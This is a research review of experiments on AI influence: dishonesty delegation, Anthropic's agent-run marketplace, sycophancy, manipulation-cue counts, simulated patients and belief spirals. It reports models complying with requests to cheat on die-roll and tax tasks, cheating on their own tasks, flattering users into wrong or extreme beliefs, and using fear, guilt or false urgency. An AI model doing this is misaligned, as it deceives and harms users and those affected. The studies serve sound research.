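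By participants' own later accounts, about a quarter of the instructions were meant as requests for some cheating, whether they were written to a person or a machine. In a second task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross as a tax. They intended to declare 83% of their income through a machine and 85% through a person, a small difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

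Human and AI agents differed much more in how often they complied with these requests. Each human agent received four sets of instructions, one of which was drawn for payment, and earned 5 cents for each roll in that set reported as the participant wanted. Two of the ten rolls were sixes, so an agent who was told to report all sixes but reported honestly would lose 40 cents if that set was drawn, or 10 cents on average. Even so, human agents fully complied with only about 40% of such requests. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98%, and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

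In the tax task, the gap between the models and people was narrower, and it arose because people compromised more often. When participants wanted to declare nothing, the models complied 61% of the time and people 26%. Both refused outright and declared the full income in 35% of cases. In the remaining cases they declared part of the income, which people did 39% of the time and the models 4%.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness made GPT-4 mostly honest in the die-roll task. The other three models usually kept cheating unless the user's message ended with an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls. Someone who wants the AI to cheat is unlikely to add such a ban, so a company would have to insert it automatically and write a separate one for each task.

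These compliance rates describe models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models vary widely in how often they cheat on their own tasks. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested seven AI models in teams. With a silent teammate, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while the other five models had cheating rates of 78% to 100%. *CheatBench* (2026) reports that telling AI agents not to cheat can substantially reduce cheating but does not reliably prevent it. Neither result shows how often these models would cheat at a user's request, so researchers would have to repeat the compliance tests with each new model.

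### Haggling with a stronger or weaker model

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded belongings for 69 of the company's employees, who had no easy way to tell how well their agent had served them. In December 2025, Claude interviewed the employees about what they would sell, what they hoped to buy and what prices they had in mind. Each received a budget of $100. The agents then posted offers and haggled without consulting the employees again.

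Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, though nobody learned this until afterward. Only one of the all-Opus runs was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

Many items sold in more than one run, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. An Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so these differences are substantial. Participants with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

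Every extra dollar for a seller comes from a buyer, so the price advantage depends on other people having the weaker model. If two Haiku agents would settle on $12 for an item, the estimates imply that two Opus agents would settle on $12.23, because the seller's advantage and the buyer's almost cancel out. The extra deals, by contrast, can benefit both sides.

Some other price comparisons in the report are less reliable. Deals between an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer averaged $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated cost of having a Haiku buyer, probably in part because the two groups of deals involved different goods. Even the estimates for identical items cover only completed deals, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

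A good price also doesn't guarantee a good purchase. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

### Whether people noticed the difference

Participants rated the fairness of their deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for those by Haiku agents. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model got worse deals but did not seem to notice.

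The fairness ratings are weak evidence for this. A used lamp can reasonably cost $12 or $14.50, so someone who looks at one deal at a time has no reason to call either price unfair, even if a better agent would have saved them the difference. Also, if the two ends of the scale stand for the buyer and the seller, a strong agent would push the ratings toward one end when it sells and toward the other when it buys, so the average could stay near 4 even if participants noticed both advantages.

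The participants also never experienced the results of having a weaker agent. Both runs that included Haiku were simulations, so nobody paid $2.45 too much for an item or received too little for one. The participants judged lists of deals, knowing that one of the four was real but not which one.

The ranking is a better test because it let people compare outcomes. Participants saw what they would have bought and sold in each run and ranked the four results from best to worst. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 35% of the time.

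That result does not show that people failed to notice. The 17 make up 61% of the group, with a 95% interval from about 42% to 76%. If two thirds of all users preferred their Opus run, a study of 28 people would have less than a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant result, which would require at least 20 of them to choose Opus. Participants also rated their satisfaction with deals made by Opus 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, which could again be chance.

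The difference may also have been too small to decide how participants ranked the runs. In the real run, the average participant made about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. A better agent would have gained them roughly $2.50 on each, or about $14 in total, not counting any extra deals. A person could easily notice that and still prefer a run in which they got an item they wanted, such as a bicycle.

Nothing depended on the rankings, so participants also had little reason to study the prices. Anthropic asked whether they would pay for an agent like this, and 46% said yes, but that question was hypothetical too. If Anthropic had held another market and charged extra for Opus, the employees' purchases would have shown whether they saw a difference worth paying for.

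## Self-reports, ratings and unpaid tasks

Anthropic's employees rated the fairness of their deals with no money depending on their answers. Many researchers study AI's effects in the same way, paying people a flat fee for their time and asking what they feel, believe or intend to do. This lets them study quarrels, politics and friendship, which are hard to turn into a choice with money at stake. Their results seem to contradict those of the paid experiments on whether flattery drives people's views apart and whether people like it.

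### Who was right in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues began by measuring how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done. On everyday requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models about 87%. (Cheng and colleagues write that the models did so about 49% more often, but their chart shows that the gap is in percentage points.)

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being in a dispute in which outsiders had blamed the person in their position, and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

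People whose chatbot had sided with them about a real conflict rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the replies as better, trusted the AI more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.55 and 2.07 points for feeling in the right and 1.04 and 1.34 points for repair. People may be easier to sway about a quarrel they have only read about than about one they remember. But the real conflicts were also more ambiguous, which could also explain the difference.

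People can easily say they are willing to apologize, so Cheng and colleagues also looked at letters that participants wrote to the other person. Among those who had met with disapproval, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with approval. Letters are closer to behavior than ratings are, but this analysis was exploratory, and apologizing is easy when nobody will receive the letter, as in the imagined disputes.

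People's ratings of an adviser can be a poor measure of the adviser's influence on them. In one of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. Those told it came from a person trusted the adviser more and rated the reply higher, but the label made no clear difference to how much the reply changed participants' views of the dispute.

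These experiments can't show how much of the effect came from flattery, because the other chatbot criticized the user. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, and they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues built a neutral version by using a second model call to remove the praise and agreement from each reply. In their test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral model. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but these are similar enough to suggest that criticism produced part of the effect they found.

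### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) did include a group that could separate the effects of flattery from those of criticism. It reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans had a short chat with GPT-4o. The chatbot validated some people's views on gun control, challenged other people's views, and had no special instructions for a third group. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

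*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot in Rathje and colleagues' study made people's attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points, and the challenging one made them less extreme by 2.28. Without a control group, the researchers would have seen only a gap of about five points between the two chatbots. They might have attributed all of it to flattery, although nearly half came from the challenge. The same could be true of the study of quarrels, which had no control group.

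The third experiment tested which part of flattery matters. Some chatbots supported or challenged people's views with facts about the issue, and others only validated or disagreed. Attitudes ended up more extreme after the supportive chatbot than after the challenging one, but only when both supplied facts. Validation explained how much people enjoyed the chat. Conlon and Schwardmann had found a similar pattern by comparing transcripts, but Rathje and colleagues randomly assigned whether the chatbot supplied facts, which makes their result better evidence that one-sided information changes attitudes more than validation does. It also means that an enjoyment rating mostly measures validation, which does little to change opinions.

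Ratings of bias were no more useful as a warning, because people rated the chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and the ones that challenged them as highly biased.

In the thirty-task study, by contrast, an ordinary chatbot made people's choices more similar. Comparing similar chatbots resolves part of the conflict. The uninstructed GPT-4o did not significantly increase extremity, and the divergence appeared only with a chatbot instructed to validate users. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot also made people's confidence diverge, but their choices did not clearly diverge.

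The remaining difference may come from the topic. Most Americans have heard the arguments about gun control many times, so a chatbot has less new information to offer than it does about an unfamiliar game with a shared fund. Alternatively, attitudes measured on a scale may change more easily than choices with consequences. In Google DeepMind's policy experiments, a conversation with the model reliably changed more beliefs than the cards did, but its effect on donations was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. To settle the question, researchers would have to measure attitudes and paid choices on the same issue with the same chatbots.

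### Searching for a rule

Some unpaid tasks have a right answer, so researchers can compare people's confidence with their performance. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Many guess a narrow rule, such as "even numbers that go up by two". In this version, the rule was that all three numbers are even.

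The 557 participants received a flat $1.10 for about five minutes' work. In each of three rounds, they stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them another example. Depending on the condition, it chose examples that fit the participant's rule, chose examples that broke it, took examples from a list of random even numbers, or had no instructions on how to choose them. In the first three conditions, all the examples obeyed the true rule.

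| Examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to break the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Left to the chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used an ordinary chatbot thus became slightly more confident and were almost always wrong. In a fifth condition, Batista and Griffiths told the chatbot to validate participants enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent. In that condition 11.8% found the rule, so praise evidently wasn't the main problem here either.

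Batista and Griffiths also prove that this can happen to a perfectly rational person who doesn't realize that the chatbot is selecting its examples. Let P(*h*) be the person's belief in a rule *h*, and P(*d* | *h*) the chance of seeing example *d* if *h* is the rule. After seeing *d*, the person's belief in *h* becomes

P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*d*)

where P(*d*) is how likely the person thought that example was overall. Now suppose that people name each rule as often as they believe in it, and that the chatbot draws its example from whatever rule they named. Across many people, example *d* then turns up with probability P(*d*), exactly as they expected. To get the average new belief, we multiply the expression above by P(*d*) and add up over all the examples. The P(*d*) terms cancel, the chances P(*d* | *h*) add up to 1, and the result is P(*h*). On average, nobody has learned anything.

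Individuals still change their minds. Suppose a person thinks the narrow rule and the true rule are equally likely, and that one in ten random even triples goes up by two. If they name the narrow rule, the chatbot offers something like 8-10-12, and their belief in it rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. If they name the true rule, the chatbot draws from all even triples. Nine times in ten the triple disproves the narrow rule, so belief in that rule averages 9%. The average across the two cases is 50%, where everyone started. A chatbot that always drew from the true rule, whatever people said, would have brought the average down to 9%.

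The proof's conclusion may be too optimistic, since it assumes that people name each rule in proportion to their belief in it. If everyone in this example named the narrow rule because it came to mind first, they would all end up 91% sure of it.

The experiment had no group that worked without AI, so the fivefold difference is between an ordinary chatbot and random evidence. Wason's participants made up their own examples, and they mostly tried ones that fit the rule they had guessed. A chatbot that does the same may be no worse than thinking alone. Conlon and Schwardmann did compare an ordinary chatbot with no chat, and they found that it improved accuracy. The different comparison could be one reason for their result, and another could be that their chatbot was able to state facts that participants didn't know.

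People also dropped out at different rates. Among those given random examples, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose examples fit their rule. But even if everyone who dropped out of the random group had failed to find the rule, about 25% of that group would have found it.

A bonus for the right answer would probably not have changed much. The card task in the Nairobi experiment is another of Wason's puzzles, and students did no better on its abstract version when the bonus was a hundred times larger.

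### Do people like being flattered?

Cheng et al. and Rathje et al. both conclude that people prefer sycophantic AI, but participants in the thirty-task study if anything liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. Testing several levels of sycophancy in one experiment helps show why.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) wrote system prompts for three versions of GPT-5.4 mini and left a fourth without one. The "objective" version had instructions to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The "soft" version was supportive but could still raise concerns, and the "hard" version put agreement ahead of accuracy. All four did about equally well on neutral exam questions, so the prompts had not made the model less knowledgeable.

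When a user kept pushing for a wrong answer on a set of questions about common misconceptions, 81.9% of the objective version's final answers were correct. The figure was 59.6% for the ordinary version, 44.7% for the soft one and 8.7% for the hard one.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three contested policies, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. The objective version scored lowest. On five-point scales, people rated it 0.64 points lower than the ordinary version for satisfaction, 0.52 lower for trust and 0.78 lower for respectfulness. Neither of the sycophantic versions scored significantly higher than the ordinary one.

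This does not mean that people preferred wrong answers, because the policies had no right answers and participants never saw the misconception test. The prompts also did not separate agreement from warmth, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed with them. A friendlier version might have disagreed just as firmly without the penalty.

The low ratings also did not correspond to worse results. In a separate experiment, 198 people wrote emails and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. Those with the objective version added about 15 words, compared with 9 for the ordinary one, but the final emails did not differ significantly in quality when graded by a language model.

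*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a similar result from an experiment by Hall and Hart. They had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that affirmed them, one that challenged them, or an ordinary one. People enjoyed the affirming chatbot more than the challenging one, but those who were challenged wrote longer replies and said they had learned more. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the affirming one.

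The table shows what each group of researchers compared with a more sycophantic chatbot.

| Study | Compared with | Which one people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A critical chatbot | The sycophantic one |
| Rathje and colleagues | A challenging chatbot | The sycophantic one |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral and a challenging chatbot | The sycophantic one (54.6% of 500 people) |
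| Hall and Hart | A challenging chatbot | The affirming one |
| Hall and Hart | An ordinary chatbot | About equal |
| Naveed and Fain | An "objective" chatbot | The sycophantic ones |
| Naveed and Fain | An ordinary chatbot | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary chatbot | If anything, the ordinary one |

These results fit the idea that people like some validation but don't want more than ordinary models already give. Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot endorsed users only about as often as commercial models do, and the alternative was a chatbot that criticized users.

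A dislike of criticism can't fully explain why people choose sycophantic chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues also offered people a neutral chatbot, and a majority still chose the sycophantic one, often saying that it understood them best. But the neutral chatbot was less warm than an ordinary one because they had removed its validating language. They did not offer an ordinary model, so the result doesn't show that people want more flattery than they already get.

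Naveed and Fain's figures count against another possible explanation, that the prompts to increase sycophancy changed the models less than the prompts to reduce it. On one set of opinion questions, the objective version agreed with the user's stated view 54.8% of the time, the ordinary version 71.7% and the hard version 89.5%. The two gaps are about equal, but only the one between the objective and ordinary versions showed up in the ratings.

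Still, each version had only about 50 raters, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point. The ordinary version already scored 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, leaving little room for a higher score. Conlon and Schwardmann avoided that ceiling by asking people to choose between chatbots. Aral, Raux and Zuo at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy are running an experiment on how people respond to different degrees of sycophancy, which could show where the preference for it levels off.

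If the pattern holds, companies have little reason to make their models more sycophantic, but they have a reason not to make them less so. Cheng and colleagues' warning that companies have an incentive for sycophancy because users prefer it therefore applies to a company considering cutting back. It is unclear how much money that incentive is worth, because hardly anyone in these experiments gave up anything to get the chatbot they preferred.

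### Paying for honest ratings

Another problem with using ratings to measure a taste for flattery is that a person who thinks they are right will give a high rating to an answer that agrees with them simply because they think it is correct. Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered an experiment to separate these two motives.

One planned experiment would have 800 US adults answer multiple-choice questions, either on English and math or on politically charged facts about groups in the US population. On 30 of the questions, participants would then see an AI answer, state how likely it was to be correct, and rate it from zero to five stars. Half would learn the right answer before rating and half only afterward. The timing matters because people who rate AI answers for developers, like the second group, usually don't know the right answer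 when they rate.

To see how misleading such ratings can be, take a participant who is right 70% of the time. In one version of the design, the AI agrees with 75% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. When it disagrees with a wrong answer, it usually gives the right one, so it corrects the participant 44% of the time. An answer that agrees is therefore correct with probability

0.7 × 0.75 / (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.45) = 80%

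and an answer that disagrees with probability

0.3 × 0.44 / (0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.55) = 39%

A rater who cares only about accuracy, and doesn't know the truth, should strongly favor answers that agree with them. Learning the truth removes that reason to favor them. If people still give more stars to a wrong answer that agreed with them than to a wrong one that didn't, they probably value the agreement itself.

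Even this comparison has a problem, because everyone who gave the same wrong answer as the AI was wrong, while some of the people it contradicted may have been right. Those people may have resented the contradiction, so their low ratings could reflect annoyance at a bad correction rather than a preference for agreement. Caprini and colleagues could avoid this by comparing ratings only among people who had answered wrongly.

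To get honest ratings, Caprini and colleagues adapted a method in which employers rate made-up résumés, knowing that researchers will use the ratings to find real candidates who suit them. An employer who exaggerates gets worse matches. In the adapted version, participants rate the kinds of answers they would like an AI assistant to give them, and their ratings affect the answers it gives. The incentive is only as strong as the participant's interest in having a better-suited AI. Caprini and colleagues also planned to ask how much people would pay for an AI that fits their ratings.

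The experiment is registered for the first days of May 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Any results will concern agreement about facts. The design deliberately keeps the wording of the answers unrelated to whether they agree, so it can't measure how much people like praise or warmth.

### Feelings without a price

An accuracy bonus works only if the researcher eventually finds out the right answer, as with a question about the tax on $50,000. Nobody can check how distressed a person is or how attached they feel to a chatbot, so no payment rule can reward them for reporting these feelings truthfully.

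Researchers could offer people money to go without their chatbot for a month and see how much they demand. The amount would measure how much people value the chatbot, but not why they value it or whether it is good for them. A person might ask for $50 because it comforts them or because it writes their reports, and someone who has become dependent on it might ask for the most even though it makes them miserable. Payment can also distort the behavior being studied, since researchers learn little about remorse from a participant who apologizes to a friend for $10.

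For such outcomes, it makes more sense to ask people repeatedly. Researchers who follow users of companion-like AI for a month rely on self-reports to track attachment. Ibrahim and colleagues also used self-reports in a three-week study of 1,364 people, who either used no AI or had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, people in the sycophantic group came to feel nearly as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives. They also reported less satisfaction with their social life, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. A single paid choice after a four-minute chat could not have detected such a gradual change.

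A self-report deserves more weight when people's behavior changes in the same direction. The letters support the reported unwillingness to repair a quarrel, since fewer people apologized in them. The preference for flattery over criticism also has some behavioral support, because participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments chose which chatbot to use as well as rating them. The lower satisfaction with Naveed and Fain's objective chatbot has no such support. People exchanged about as many messages with it as with the others, although the required minimum number of messages may have hidden a difference.

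Choices in the thirty-task study showed no clear sign of the greater confidence found in self-reports. The more extreme political attitudes that people reported have not yet been matched by paid choices either, but an experiment could test for this by letting participants donate real money to a campaign on either side of the gun debate.

Social satisfaction dropped, but people reported spending as much time with others as before. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the change was in perception, not behavior. But the time was also self-reported, and it doesn't show whether people confided in the friends they saw. In another of their experiments, people were more likely to feel they had already talked a problem through enough after a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot. If that feeling keeps them from raising the problem with a friend, the friend might notice a change before the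 two spend less time together.

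## Benchmarks, simulated users and simulated participants

Companies can rarely wait for a three-week study of 1,364 people before releasing a new model, so they often test it using substitutes for people. Benchmarks use fixed prompts, while simulated users can ask follow-up questions and raise objections. Both score the tested model's behavior, such as how often it agrees with a false claim. A simulated participant is a language model that makes the choices in an experiment in place of a person, which lets researchers calculate an effect as if they had recruited people.

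All three methods are fast and cheap, and nobody gets hurt if the tested model gives dangerous advice. But their scores are evidence of a model's influence only if they predict what real people do.

### Scoring 102 models by their first replies

Conlon and Schwardmann produced a score that they could compare with human choices. They took the 60 prewritten opening messages from their experiment, one for each leaning in each of the thirty tasks, and sent them with the baseline chatbot's instructions to 102 other models from 17 companies. They then had Claude count the arguments in each first reply. The score was the share of arguments that supported the user's side, so a reply with three for and two against would score 60%.

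Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average. About 74% scored lower than the baseline chatbot, and all scored lower than the more sycophantic one. Scores have shown no clear trend since 2024, but Conlon and Schwardmann had to switch to a newer version of Claude for models they added after April 2026, which could hide a small change. About 27% of the time, they found no arguments for either side and counted the result as 50%, so a model that gives very few arguments looks balanced.

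In the experiment itself, choices converged less when the first replies were more supportive. A supportiveness score ten percentage points higher went with 0.07 SD less convergence (95% interval about 0.03 to 0.11), or about a third of the baseline chatbot's effect. We would therefore expect a new model that scored ten points higher than the baseline chatbot to narrow the gap between opposite leanings by about 0.15 SD instead of 0.22.

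This prediction assumes that ten points mean the same thing for every model. The slope comes from comparing different tasks and two sets of instructions, and only two models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, talked to participants. The two models had similar effects under the baseline instructions. Under the more sycophantic instructions, GPT-4o still made choices more alike, but GPT-5.2 did not. A good score would have to predict such differences, and two models are too few to test whether this score does.

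### Counting manipulative cues

The DeepMind study gives a reason to doubt that such scores always work. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model search the replies in their policy experiments for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model writing them was instructed to manipulate people, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal.

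In the policy experiments, the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes, which covered beliefs and commitments, even though a developer who relied on these counts would consider the first version more than three times as manipulative.

The evidence covers only policy conversations, because Akbulut and colleagues had not checked their automatic cue counts on other topics. They did not count cues in finance and health, where the instructions to manipulate did change some beliefs more, so more cues might have gone with more influence there.

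Adding up the cues may also be a mistake, because a simple total would treat them as equally dangerous. People were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other groups or made the person doubt their surroundings. But these are correlations, not corrected for the number of comparisons, and the model may have appealed to guilt because the person was already resisting.

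When Akbulut and colleagues generated synthetic conversations, the model used manipulative cues more often than it did with real people, whichever instructions it had. They think simulated participants probably behave differently from real ones in conversation. A developer who tested only with simulated users would have overestimated how often this model uses such cues with real people.

### Simulated patients and real people

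Simulated users can also make a model look more helpful than it is. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose the right level of care, from self-care to an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website.

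The researchers then repeated the experiment with a language model as the patient. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the three medical advisers.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient, after talking to the model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real person, after talking to the model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

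The control group named a relevant condition significantly more often than the people who used a chatbot, and did about as well at choosing care. The models could give most of the correct answers, but the people using them did not come away with those answers.

Some accuracy was lost because people left out important details. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but they suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only 34% of their suggestions were right. People were only slightly better at picking among them, and 39% of the conditions in their final answers were right.

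Simulated patients also varied much less than real ones. The researchers ran ten simulated conversations for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. In 26 combinations, all ten patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. The simulations also didn't reliably identify the scenarios that people would find hard. If every simulated patient got one scenario right and another wrong, real people would on average be right only 20 to 33 percentage points more often in the first scenario, depending on the model. The simulated results for naming medical conditions had no relationship to the real ones.

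A benchmark was no better at predicting how people would do when using the models. The models usually passed medical exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%.

The participants received a fixed £2.25 and were not ill. Someone with a real headache can describe it in more detail and has more reason to pay attention, so the study may exaggerate the difference between real and simulated patients. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

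Researchers can check a simulator before relying on it, but they have to compare it with the right people. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025) had three physicians play patients and chose the language model that came closest to them. But physicians know which symptoms matter, and many of the people in the Oxford study did not. The results were similar when another language model played the patient, but both models could be wrong about real patients.

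### Simulated participants

Simulated participants have to reproduce an experiment's effect, which can be harder than predicting people's answers. Suppose people give a stranger $1.00 without advice and $1.20 after talking to a chatbot. A simulation that predicts $1.10 for everyone is off by only 10 cents per person, but it shows no effect from the chatbot.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers validate such simulations, describes simulated people that predicted individuals' answers 88% as accurately as those individuals reproduced their own answers when they repeated the experiments. But in the largest set of replications the review covers, language models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Researchers who use simulated participants to study AI influence could therefore report that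 a chatbot sways people when it does not.

Some of those effects may be real but too small to detect in the human samples. Another likely cause is that simulated people are too similar to one another, as the simulated patients were. When answers barely vary, even a tiny difference between groups looks reliable, and looks large when measured in standard deviations.

A more modest idea is to run a small pilot with real people, train a language model on the results, and use it to generate more participants. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tested this approach on two trials that used incentives and nudges to encourage vaccination. In all eight comparisons, the simulated effects depended on what the pilot had found, so any error in the pilot would carry over to the simulation.

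The copies can make the result look more certain than it is. If researchers add 2,000 simulated participants to 200 real ones, the usual formula shrinks the margin of error by a factor of √11, or about 3.3, even though they have learned nothing new about people. The evidence for the copying is stronger than the evidence about accuracy, because the human trials were too imprecise to show whether any one version of the model had got the size of the effect right.

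Researchers can also save money by using an AI in place of a human interviewer. In *Evaluating Behavioral Interventions at Scale with AI* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2026), an AI interviewed 2,719 real social media users. It either drew out people's own reasons for using social media less, explored the pros and cons with them, gave direct advice, or, in the control group, asked neutral questions about how they spent their time.

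All three of the other interviews increased people's stated motivation to cut back, by 0.21 to 0.52 SD compared with the neutral interview. Chopra and colleagues also used real money to measure how much participants would pay for an app blocker. Only the interview that drew out people's own reasons clearly raised this amount, by 82 cents from an average of $3.00. The estimated effects of the other two were positive but could be due to chance. Two weeks later, people who had received direct advice reported the largest drop in social media use, 24 minutes a day compared with 11 or 12 for the others. The best interview depended on the outcome measured, so a researcher using a simulation that correctly predicted motivation could still have chosen the wrong interview for reducing use.

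### Belief spirals in ideal reasoners

Researchers can also simulate a user with equations instead of a language model. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to study people who become certain of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot. One organization has documented almost 300 such cases.

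In the model, a user wants to know whether a claim is true and starts out undecided. In each round she states an opinion, and the more she believes something, the more likely she is to say it. The chatbot has two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth. With probability π, it gives the reply that best supports what she just said, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it passes on one of the two pieces at random.

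A naive user believes that the chatbot always picks at random. By Bayes' rule, each reply then changes her odds by a factor of

0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5

in whichever direction the reply points. To become 99% sure of a falsehood, she needs odds of 99 to 1. Since 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130, this takes 12 more replies in favor of the falsehood than against it. With an impartial chatbot, that happens in less than 1% of conversations, because the evidence tends to point toward the truth. With a chatbot that always flatters, it happens in half of them. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and found that even π = 0.1 made these spirals significantly more common.

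Preventing the chatbot from making things up helps but doesn't solve the problem. If the user states a false opinion, a truthful but sycophantic chatbot can support it unless both pieces of evidence point the other way. It therefore offers support 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot. A user who already holds the false opinion can become more certain of it without hearing anything untrue.

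Chandra and colleagues also modeled an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and works out how sycophantic it is from its replies. Spirals became much rarer, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5 they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. At higher values of π, the user could detect the sycophancy more easily.

These spirals differ from the convergence in the thirty-task study mainly in what users believe about the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann assume that people expect about the right amount of flattery and correct for it, as the informed user tries to do. Bayes' rule limits how often the informed user can be misled, but not how often the naive user can. If the informed user's expectations about the chatbot are right on average, she should be right about 99% of the time when she is 99% sure. Starting from even odds, she can therefore become that sure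 of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible.

Naivety alone isn't enough to cause a spiral, though. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, the chatbot gives its slanted advice only once, and even naive users usually converge. In the spiral model, each reply depends on the opinion the user has just stated, which depends on the earlier replies.

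This feedback takes time to build, and participants in the thirty-task study received only four or five replies per conversation. The naive user needs at least 12 to become 99% sure of a falsehood. The experiment therefore can't rule out spirals in conversations that last for weeks. Researchers could look for early signs of a spiral by having people discuss the same factual question over many rounds and paying them for accurate beliefs along the way.

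### Whether a model's answers predict its advice

Questionnaires designed for people are another cheap way to test a model. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, asked whether a model's answers about risk predict how risky its advice is. They gave 54 models a survey, with questions such as how likely the model would be to take a skydiving class, and a series of choices between lotteries and guaranteed payments. The models also advised people on real dilemmas, such as whether to start a new career. The main analysis used the 29 models that were capable and consistent enough for their answers to be meaningful.

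A model that scored one point higher on the survey's seven-point scale recommended the riskier option about 5 percentage points more often. Five newer models roughly fit the same pattern. The models' lottery choices did not predict their advice, even in a version with prizes of $1,000 or more. With $10 prizes, many models calculated which option was worth more on average, so their answers hardly differed.

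Fish and colleagues also tested 547 people and found that unpaid survey answers predicted whether participants preferred riskier advice about their own dilemmas, while paid lottery choices did not. The preferences for advice were unpaid too, which may have given the survey an advantage. A one-in-ten chance of being paid for a $10 lottery also has little in common with changing careers. Still, paid choices are not always the better measure, because they can be a poor guide to decisions of a different kind.

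The survey scores are some evidence of the advice a model will give, but not of whether anyone will take it or whether the model fits its advice to the user. Fish and colleagues found no clear sign that models gave riskier advice to people who were more willing to take risks, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule this out.

### Screening many models and calibrating the scores

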